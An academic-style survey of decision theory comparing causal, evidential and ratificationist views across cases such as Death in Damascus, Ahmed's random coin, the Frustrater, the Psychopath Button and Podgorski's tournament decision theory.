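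An evidential theorist who does not aim to agree with causal theory can accept all of this, but she cannot then rely on deliberation to lead her to one particular state of indecision. When the cities are equally attractive and Death is equally reliable about both, staying and fleeing have the same evidential value at every point on Khan's path. So if the man starts out 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he will still be 90% confident when he finishes deliberating.

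### Choosing when the options are tied

A causal theorist who does reach equilibrium still has to act. In the Murder Lesion problem, Mary finds shooting and refraining equally good when she is 50% confident that she has the lesion. With the figures used earlier, this happens when she is 60% confident that she will shoot.

Joyce (2012) holds in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that rationality requires Mary only to maximise causal expected utility in light of all her available evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce thinks that Egan misapplies causal decision theory by making agents choose before they have considered all this evidence. As Armendt explains the view, the evidence includes whatever Mary can learn from her own deliberation at no cost. She should therefore keep deliberating until she reaches equilibrium, and may then pick either option.

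Armendt does not think she has to reach equilibrium. At every moment, causal theory recommends the option that is best by her current beliefs. If she is 10% confident that she will shoot, shooting is worth 6.25 and the theory recommends it. If she is 90% confident, shooting is worth −3.75 and the theory recommends refraining. Neither recommendation is a mistake, because each fits the beliefs she has at the time. If she gets tired or has to act, she should follow the latest recommendation.

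This also lets Armendt explain Egan's intuition that shooting is irrational. Mary first prefers to shoot, then realises that this preference suggests she has the lesion, and so prefers to refrain. Egan stops there without saying why. After one more step, Mary would think that she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting would look better again.

In practice, the two views differ mainly when deliberation takes time or effort. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that an agent may then stop early. Finding the exact equilibrium in a lopsided problem can be hard, so Armendt suggests that someone who sees that deliberation would end in a tie should just pick an option.

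Frank Arntzenius has a stricter view, according to Armendt: a rational agent must already be in equilibrium when she decides, and she breaks the tie by performing a mixed act whose probabilities match her beliefs about what she will do. Arntzenius also counts foreseeable regret against an act, whereas Joyce and Armendt think it can be rational to do something one expects to regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

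The advice to pick works only if the agent cannot foresee how she will pick. If Mary knows that she always settles ties in alphabetical order, she can work out that she will refrain. She is then no longer 60% confident that she will shoot, and the options are no longer tied. Schwarz makes a related objection to treating equilibrium as merely a state of belief. He wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, and a theory that specifies only how confident she should be about her own act does not do this.

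### Refusing a random coin

The blog post *Dicing with death* describes an objection that Ahmed published in 2014. The man in Damascus can pay a small fee to have a coin toss determine where he goes, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. If he chooses for himself, he will almost certainly die, whereas the coin gives him an even chance of survival. Yet causal theory seems to imply that he should not pay.

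Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, apply the objection to an agent at equilibrium. They use a version in which Death's predictions are perfect, survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. They describe four ways for a causal theorist to end his reversals. He can go on believing that he will stay even as he rides to Aleppo, keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives, give up after some number of rounds and go wherever then looks better, or choose by a method whose result Death can predict but he cannot.

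With the fourth method, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Arntzenius and Joyce, the agent ends up 49.95% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Staying is then worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and fleeing is worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares write $500,500, but their payoffs give $499,500.) Someone offers him a truly random coin for $1. If he tosses it, he has a 50% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of having to pay for the journey, so the toss is worth $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499. He declines because this is $1 less than he expects from either staying or fleeing.

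But he also knows that he will certainly die if he declines. An evidential theorist uses this knowledge directly. She values staying at $0, fleeing at −$1,000 and buying the coin at $499,499, so she buys it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the causal theorist's refusal "wildly irrational". Under their own functional decision theory, an agent considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best outcome, taking into account that Death has predicted that output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses Ahmed's case to argue for functional decision theory, on the grounds that causal theory leaves out some ways outcomes can depend on a choice.

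Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's case. A causal theorist can point out that Death is already committed to one city and that the man is free to go to the other. The coin is just as likely to send him to the wrong city as to the right one. If he has no idea which is which, he gains nothing by paying for a coin when he could pick a city for free.

This reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that one-boxers end up richer because there is more money in the room when they choose. People who buy the coin do not start in a better position than people who refuse it, since both groups face one safe city and one unsafe one. Yet half the buyers survive, and everyone who refuses dies. The causal theorist has to say that those who refused could have survived for free and predictably did not.

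### Problems without any stable answer

In Skyrms's model, the value of being undecided is the average of the options' values, weighted by the agent's inclination towards each. Given this assumption, every finite problem has at least one equilibrium. Schwarz denies that the assumption always holds. He thinks of indecision as a state that causes an act, with chance determining which one. If Death can foresee how this state will end, being undecided can be worse than any of the options.

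Suppose Death predicts outright decisions correctly 60% of the time, but always foresees where an undecided person will end up. Dying is worth −10 and surviving is worth 0. The table shows the conditional values, including those of being evenly undecided.

| Under assessment | Supposing Aleppo | Supposing even indecision | Supposing Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −6 | −5 | −4 |
| Even indecision | −5 | −10 | −5 |
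| Damascus | −4 | −5 | −6 |

If the man supposes that he has decided on Aleppo, there is a 60% chance that Death will be there, so Damascus looks better. Likewise, Aleppo looks better if he supposes that he has decided on Damascus. Being evenly undecided is again unstable, since deciding outright on either city would then be worth −5 instead of −10.

Indecision is also unstable when he leans towards one city. If his inclination towards Aleppo is x, the state of indecision is still worth −10, while an outright decision is worth −10x for Aleppo and −10(1 − x) for Damascus. The better of these decisions is always worth at least −5, so no state of indecision is stable. No option is ratifiable either.

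A commenter on the post objects that the problem does have an equilibrium. If indecision is an option and is always worth −10, the man can give it zero probability and divide his confidence equally between the two cities, which are then tied at −5. But this seems to be the same state of indecision that the theory forbids him to choose. The commenter concludes that causal theorists should not count indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees, but insists that a theory which recommends indecision must take account of the harm it can do. He imagines that Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure of what he will do. It would then be better to just pick one of the cities, even though neither is ratifiable.

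Schwarz considers several answers to such problems: every option might be irrational, decision theory might give no advice, it might be indeterminate what is rational, or a backup rule might permit some unstable options and not others. He is tempted to say that the man should decide outright on either city, because this gives him a 40% chance of survival and any reason against one city would count equally against the other. Evidential decision theory supports the same advice without a backup rule, since each city has an evidential value of −6 and indecision has a value of −10.

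He then asks whether such a rule should also apply when a ratifiable option exists. In his example, the god Dionysos has predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, even if she gets there through indecision. Dionysos will subject her to an unpleasant orgy if she goes to Aleppo or Damascus as predicted. If he predicted Homs, he will poison everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god will torture her if she goes to Homs, whatever Dionysos predicted.

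| Option | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable option, although it seems crazy to go there. Schwarz thinks that a stable state of indecision would need an inclination of at least 60% towards Homs. By his own test, however, 10% is enough if Dionysos is certain to be right. If the agent is inclined 45% towards each of the other cities, being undecided is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9. Deciding on Aleppo or Damascus would be worth −2.95, and deciding on Homs −11, so she has no incentive to leave this state. But it is an odd state to recommend, because it gives her a one-in-ten chance of being tortured.

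Schwarz sees how a rational agent might defend going to Homs by saying that Dionysos foresaw her rationality and has already prepared the gas, just as a two-boxer says that the predictor has already left the box empty. Alternatively, she might first compare groups of options and treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single choice. If she supposes that she will go to one of the two and thinks each equally likely, they are worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10, so the group is ratifiable even though neither of its members is. She would then rule out Homs. Since being undecided between the other two cities is unstable, this proposal would allow her to go to either.

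## Where the views part: added options, safe options and exploitation

Going to Homs looks like a mistake because its main advantage is that the two better cities form a cycle. Adding an option to a problem can create a cycle of this kind where there was none. The theories then disagree about whether the new option matters, even when nobody would choose it.

### Whether an unchosen option can change the verdict

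The following table gives the conditional values of three options.

| Option under assessment | Supposing X | Supposing Y | Supposing Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Z | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose first that Z is unavailable, so only the first two rows and columns count. X and Y are both ratifiable, and X has an evidential value of 5, while Y has a value of 1. Plain evidential theory, lexical ratificationism and Weirich's rule all recommend X.

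When Z is added, the best reply to X is Z and the best reply to Z is X, so these two options form a cycle and only Y is ratifiable. A lexical ratificationist therefore switches from X to Y and loses 4 units of evidential value, even though Z has the lowest evidential value of the three options. Plain evidential theory still recommends X. So does Weirich's rule, because the incentive to leave X for Z starts a path that leads back to X.

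A ratificationist can reply that Z gives the agent a new reason to be dissatisfied with X. If she takes X, she will believe that Z would have paid 6, whereas without Z she would have believed that nothing could pay more than 5. A critic of ratificationism will answer that this is a reason to compare X with Z, and that X is still as good compared with Y as it was before Z was added.

Small changes to the case can also reverse the ratificationist's verdict. If the agent can use a chance device, and the predictor can foresee the mixture but not the result, an even mixture of X and Z is ratifiable and worth 2.5, and she prefers it to Y. But if using the device costs even one cent, the mixture is no longer ratifiable and she goes back to choosing Y.

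Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, discusses Alpha, the principle that a permissible option remains permissible when other options are removed. Lexical ratificationism violates Alpha here, since Y is permissible only while Z is available. Plain evidential theory satisfies Alpha as long as removing an option doesn't change the conditional probabilities.

Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, proves that this advantage is close to unique. Suppose a theory gives each option an overall rank, and the comparison between any two options depends only on their four conditional values. Given options A and B, add an option C such that the four conditional values for A and C are all equal. A and C then have the same rank, so A must compare with B exactly as C does. But the off-diagonal values for A and B need not match those for C and B, so they cannot affect the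 comparison. That leaves only the diagonal values, which are the evidential values.

A two-boxer who wants to rank options by their conditional values must therefore let added options matter in some cases. Spencer argues that added options should sometimes matter. In his example, there is a white box and a black box, one containing $100 and the other empty. The agent points to a box with either hand and receives its contents, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she will not choose. Its predictions are 90% reliable when she points with her right hand but only 50% reliable when she points with her left.

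The evidential value of pointing with the right hand is 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15, and that of pointing with the left hand is 50. Spencer thinks she should use her left hand, although pointing to the same box with her right would pay $5 more wherever the money is. But if she may point only to the white box, he thinks she must use her right hand, because she then faces a Newcomb problem. If he is right about both cases, Alpha is false.

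Lexical ratificationism and Weirich's original rule match his verdicts in both cases. Plain evidential theory recommends the left hand in both, while the amended version of Weirich's rule, which allows only best replies, recommends the right.

### Gallow's account of a smaller decision

Causal theorists seem to face the same difficulty in Gallow's cycle of three boxes. Suppose the agent may take only A or B, but there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected C. Whichever box she supposes she will take, B looks $70 better than A. Likewise, C looks better than B when A is unavailable, and A looks better than C when B is unavailable. Any box that is permissible when all three are available is therefore impermissible in one of the pairs. Evidential theory avoids this because every box has an evidential value of 0 in every pair.

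Gallow replies that the choice between A and B is not a smaller version of the choice among all three boxes. On the natural view, one decision is a smaller version of another if the options they share have the same utilities in each state, and each state has the same probability given each of those options. Gallow adds that the extra options must not form a cycle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. A pairwise preference is the preference the agent should have if only those two options were available. Adding C gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B, because A is preferable to C and C is preferable to B.

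He considers and rejects two other conditions. The first requires the agent's probabilities for her own acts to be the same in both decisions. Removing C would then give a smaller version of the decision only if she had been certain not to choose C, so a principle like Alpha would hardly ever apply. The second requires each state to have the same overall probability in both decisions. Since these probabilities change as she makes up her mind, she would face a new decision whenever she deliberated.

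Gallow's own condition does not justify every theory's reversals. He describes boxes F, F\* and G and a predictor that is 80% reliable. If it predicted F or F\*, it put $50 in each of them. If it predicted G, it put $60 in G. An agent who thinks all three choices equally likely assigns F a causal expected value of 30 and G one of 24. If F\* is removed and she thinks the two remaining choices equally likely, F is worth 25 and G is worth 30. Orthodox causal theory therefore recommends F when F\* is available and G when it is not, even though F\* is a duplicate of F and introduces no cycle of pairwise preferences on Gallow's account. Plain evidential theory recommends G in both cases, because it gives G an expected value of 48 and F one of 40.

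The condition doesn't exempt the ratificationist's move from X to Y when Z is added either. When only X and Z are available, neither is ratifiable, and she prefers X because it has the higher evidential value. When only Y and Z are available, both are ratifiable, and she prefers Y for the same reason. She also prefers X to Y, so her pairwise preferences don't form a cycle. The cycle between X and Z is one of best replies, and Gallow's exemption covers only cycles of pairwise preference.

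Weirich's rule has a similar problem in the table that illustrated Rabinowicz's objection from dominance. It ranks B above A and above C in pairwise choices, but recommends A when all three are available. In Spencer's pointing example, however, the exemption applies to both rules, because their pairwise rankings form a cycle in Gallow's sense. They rank pointing at the white box with the right hand above pointing at it with the left, and pointing at the white box with the left hand above pointing at the black box with the right, but the two right-handed options tie. A theorist who accepts Gallow's condition can therefore allow an added option to matter in Spencer's example and still reject the move to Y.

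### Whether following the chain costs money

In the variation with an assistant, the agent names box A. The assistant then withdraws C and offers to take B for $60. The table shows the conditional values at that point.

| Option under assessment | Supposing she keeps A | Supposing she pays for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | −70 |
| Pay for B | 10 | −60 |

A causal theorist pays because paying looks $10 better in both columns. For the same reason, paying is the only ratifiable option and keeping A fails Weirich's test, so a ratificationist and a follower of Weirich's rule also pay. A plain evidential theorist keeps A because its expected value is 0, while that of paying is −60.

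Knowing about the offer in advance does not help the agent. Suppose she knows that the assistant will offer B if she names A, C if she names B, and A if she names C, always for $60 and without the third box. Whichever she names, she will pay to change it. The boxes return nothing on average, so she loses $60 on average each time she plays.

The assistant profits from a ratificationist only because he withdraws the third box. If she could pay $60 for either B or C, the three options would form a cycle again. Under both lexical ratificationism and Weirich's rule, she should then compare the options' evidential values and keep A.

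Gallow also shows that a causal theorist will pay to change the order in which she receives her options. If she doesn't pay, she may take A or go on to choose between B and C. If she pays $60, she may take B or go on to choose between A and C. She knows that she would choose C over B and A over C. Without paying, she in effect chooses between A and C, and takes A. After paying, she in effect chooses between B and A, and takes B. Her first decision is therefore between A for free and B for $60, and she pays. But she could have had B for free by declining to pay, refusing A and then taking B.

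Causal theorists blame their poorer results in Newcomb's problem on how much money was in front of them. Gallow admits that they cannot explain this loss the same way. Someone indifferent between the boxes would never pay to switch, and so would do better with the same amounts in the same boxes.

An evidential theorist can also pay and get nothing in return. In another of Gallow's examples, which draws on work by Ian Wells, she chooses between boxes L and M on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. If a 90% reliable predictor expected her to choose L, L contains $100 and M contains $110. If it expected M, L is empty and M contains $10. Oliver has looked inside and wants to tell her what he saw. She knows that if he told her, she would take M, which has an evidential value of 20, while L has a value of 90. She will therefore give up $60 of his money to keep him quiet, since L would still be worth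 30, more than M. Whatever the predictor expected, Oliver ends up $70 worse off than if she had listened and taken M.

### Losses that commitment would prevent

Both agents could avoid these losses if they could commit themselves. The causal theorist would name a box and commit to refusing the assistant's offer. The evidential theorist would commit to taking L and then let Oliver speak, since L without the payment is worth 90 to her.

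Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend standard decision theory by blaming losses of this kind on the agent's inability to commit. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) calls the general idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, an unwelcome result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a future course of action.

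One of their cases involves infinitely many choices. Satan cuts an apple into pieces worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. She loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting any one piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many, so she gains by accepting it whatever she does about the rest. She therefore accepts them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9. If she could commit to stopping after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the penalty. She suffers the same loss whether she follows causal or evidential theory, as long as she treats her choices as independent.

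Meacham takes another case from Reed Richter, in which the man from the Damascus case starts halfway between the two cities and chooses each step separately. Either city is an hour away, he has five hours before nightfall, and he is thirsty. As he walks towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns back. If he follows causal theory, he wanders for about four hours before he heads for the nearer city. He would avoid this wandering if he could commit himself to one city. An evidential theorist who expects Death wherever she goes has no such reason to turn back, since she can get a drink sooner in the nearer city.

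Meacham points out that a causal theorist who accepts the Binding Principle also strengthens the argument that one-boxers are richer. Arntzenius had answered this argument with an example of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she is told, a bet on the Red Sox wins more or loses less than a bet on the Yankees, so an evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist can expect to win $7.

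But an evidential theorist who could bind herself before hearing the prediction would bet on the Yankees. The Binding Principle therefore excuses her loss. It does not excuse the causal theorist's smaller winnings in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor acts before she is born, because binding herself now cannot change what is in the box.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Her success in that problem does not explain why a theory's advice is acceptable in the original one. He compares the principle with the claim that cases of instability don't matter because the agent would be fine if she had a chance device.

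Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which a result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This gives little help in the cases above. Without binding, evidential theory avoids the assistant's $60 charge and causal theory avoids paying to silence Oliver, so by Meacham's standard each loss counts against the theory that leads to it.

Meacham describes "cohesive" decision theory to show that a theory can avoid such losses more generally. An agent who follows it works out which complete strategy has the highest expected utility given her initial beliefs, then does whatever that strategy prescribes for her present situation, as she would have bound herself to do. But under the evidential version, she should take one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent, and an alcoholic should go to a bar for the company even if she expects to give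 in and drink, because the best strategy is to go there and not drink.

Gallow accepts that causal theorists will lose money. Like Schwarz on Newcomb insurance, he treats the agent at each stage as a separate person. He compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person acts rationally and the group suffers. He adds that evidential and causal theorists can each decide whether rationality requires people to carry out their earlier plans, and that either can avoid these losses by saying it does. The losses would then count against choosing one step at a time, whichever value the agent uses at each step. Someone who thinks each choice must be rational on its own has less reason to be troubled by the losses.

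### Taking a safe option outside a cycle

Spencer and Wells's Frustrater case tests whether an agent should leave a cycle for an option that is never the best reply. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

| Option | Predictor expected box A | Predictor expected box B | Predictor expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

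Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are evenly divided. Each box has an evidential value of 7.5, so an evidential theorist takes the envelope. If she supposes she will take box A, box B is worth 92.5, and vice versa. If she supposes she will take the envelope, each box is worth 50. No option is ratifiable, so a lexical ratificationist also compares evidential values and takes the envelope.

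Weirich's original rule gives the same answer, because a path leads from the envelope to a box and back. But the amended version rules out the envelope because it is never a best reply, so the agent must choose between two boxes worth 7.5 each.

Spencer and Wells appeal to stable access to defend the envelope against causal theory, which always favours a box. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues instead that people prefer the envelope because they dislike risk, and that a causal theory can allow for this.

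He uses a theory developed by Lara Buchak. The agent starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability that she will get at least that much. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25% of it. Suppose she is 50% confident that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% confident that it expected each box. Box A is then worth

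0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

and so is box B. She therefore takes the envelope, although an ordinary causal theorist with the same beliefs would value each box at 50.

Solomon also considers an agent who deliberates until she reaches equilibrium. If she is neutral about risk, her confidence that she will take the envelope falls to zero. If she has this degree of risk aversion and the predictor is 90% reliable, she ends up indifferent among all three options and about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

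This is weaker than Spencer and Wells's view that she must take the envelope. Solomon replies that requiring her to take it whatever her attitude to risk would mean relying on the evidence her choice provides, which causal theorists already refuse to do in Newcomb's problem. Those who think it irrational to be averse to risks in utility can instead dismiss the preference for the envelope. They already need to explain why people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with higher expected utility when there is no predictor.

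We can test Solomon's explanation by making the safe option risky. Suppose the envelope contains a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $80, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. With r(p) = p², the ticket is worth only 20, while at least one box is worth 25 or more whatever the agent believes about the prediction, so Solomon's risk-averse agent will never choose the ticket. An evidential theorist still values the ticket at 40 and each box at 7.5. Anyone who would still choose the ticket has a reason other than risk aversion. Solomon concedes that risk aversion makes no difference in the similar case of the random coin, and takes this as a sign that his explanation does not cover too much.

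Spencer adds an earlier stage to the problem, in which the agent chooses between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. An ordinary causal theorist takes the $35 because she expects that in the other room she would choose a box and probably get nothing, even though she could take the $40 envelope there. Solomon answers that a risk-averse causal theorist will take the envelope and can therefore enter the second room.

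But if she is confident that she will take the envelope, she should also think the predictor expected this. At 90% confidence, with the rest evenly divided, each box has a risk-weighted value of 45.25 and looks better than the envelope. If she expects to reach the equilibrium, she gives herself about a 15% chance of choosing a box. With the same risk aversion, the second room is then worth only about 30 to her, so she still takes the $35. Solomon's reply explains why she might choose the envelope once she is in the room, but it doesn't give her a good reason to enter.

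### What stability costs

Gallow's proof that stable theories violate the Sure Thing Principle applies to both lexical ratificationism and plain evidential decision theory, since neither uses the agent's confidence about what she will do. The proof assumes that a stable theory can compare any two options, and that if A is at least as rational as B, and B is at least as rational as C, then A is at least as rational as C.

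Gallow makes two further assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if, for each rival, there is a fixed amount such that the option always pays less than that amount and the rival always pays more. Evidential theorists can agree, since this does not rule out one-boxing, which can pay $1,000,000 while two-boxing can pay as little as $1,000. The second is that, for a risk-neutral agent, the theory treats expected amounts like known amounts, so only the table of conditional values matters.

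An example shows how the proof works. Suppose that, whatever the agent chooses, there is a 20% chance that box A contains 1 and box B contains nothing. Otherwise, a predictor that is certain to be right has put 1 in the box she does not choose. A is better in the first case and ties with B in the second, where the two boxes are in the same position. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.

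The conditional values for the whole problem are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B on the supposition of A, and 1 for A and 0 for B on the supposition of B. Under the principle, the agent ignores any state she cannot influence in which both options have the same value. Adding such a state that is possible only if she chooses A shrinks the difference between the entries in A's column, and may raise or lower both. A stable theory that obeys the principle must therefore give the same ranking if we add a constant to a column or multiply it by a positive number. If we subtract 0.2 from each entry in A's column and divide by 0.6, the entries become 0 and 1. This gives the table for the symmetrical part of the problem, in which A and B tie, so the theory must also rank them equally in the whole problem, where A was supposed to be better.

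The result matters for the Psychopath Button because the same rescaling applies there. Adding 90 to both entries in the column for pressing and dividing by 90 turns −90 and 0 into 0 and 1. Dividing the column for refraining by 10 turns 10 and 0 into 1 and 0. Pressing and refraining are then symmetrical, so a stable theory that satisfies the principle must count them as equally rational. Anyone who thinks Paul should refrain because he has so much more to lose by pressing must give up either stability or the principle.

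Gallow proves a similar result for a weaker principle, which applies only when both options have exactly the same outcome if some proposition is false. For this proof, he assumes that removing an option that does badly in the strong sense never changes which of the others are rational. Orthodox causal theory violates this assumption. In his example, door P pays $100 and door X loses $100. Door Q pays $101 if the predictor expected X, and nothing otherwise. According to causal theory, an agent who is more than about 99% confident that she will choose X should choose Q, but if X is unavailable, she should choose P. Evidential theory and ratificationism recommend P in both cases.

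The theorem is harder for a lexical ratificationist to accept than for a one-boxer. The ratificationist takes two boxes because she cannot influence their contents, yet she ranks refraining above pressing in the Psychopath Button case.

### Comparing options in pairs

Podgorski compares options two at a time, using the same measure that Wedgwood's view suggests for a choice between two options. Option A defeats option B when

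U_A(A) − U_A(B) > U_B(B) − U_B(A)

This favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and not pressing the button in the Psychopath Button, without using the agent's confidence about her own acts. In the Frustrater, it favours the envelope, which scores −10, over either box, each of which scores −32.5.

This comparison can conflict with evidential theory even when both options are ratifiable. In one of Podgorski's examples, box A contains $10,000 if the predictor expected the agent to choose A. If it expected B, it put $1,000 in box B and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account. Evidential theory and lexical ratificationism recommend B, because choosing it is evidence that she already has the million. Podgorski's rule recommends A, because if she chooses A she gets $10,000 more than B would have given her, while if she chooses B she gets only $1,000 more than A would have.

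With three or more options, Podgorski treats these comparisons as matches in a tournament. There are several ways to pick the winners. The one he uses for illustration permits every option in the smallest group whose members each defeat every option outside it. An option that defeats all the others is therefore the only permissible choice. If all the options belong to a single cycle of defeats, as Gallow's three boxes do, the agent may take any of them.

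Podgorski tests this approach on a problem by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, in which the predictor is certain to be right.

| Crate | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only C is ratifiable, so a ratificationist takes C and expects nothing, while an evidential theorist takes A and expects 1,000. In Podgorski's tournament, B defeats A, C defeats B and A defeats C, so all three are permissible. Without C, only B would be. Podgorski accepts that adding C makes A permissible, since no crate is clearly better than both of the others.

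He also shows that, under this method, adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible, and a dominated option is never the only permissible one. But adding a permissible option can still have odd effects. In the table of X, Y and Z, X defeats Y, while Z ties with both. Only the group of all three meets Podgorski's condition, so adding Z makes both Y and Z permissible. If Z were worth −1.1 instead of −1 on the supposition that she chooses it, X would defeat both Y and Z and be the only permissible option.

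Podgorski's method also applies to some endless progressions. In the row of numbered boxes with payoffs of 1 and 2, each box defeats the one before it and ties with every box that is not next to it. The whole row is the only group that defeats everything outside it, so the agent may take any box. In the row where box m is worth 1 − 1/m whatever the predictor expects, every box defeats all the earlier ones. The boxes from any number upwards therefore defeat the rest, but there is no smallest group of this kind, so the method selects no box.
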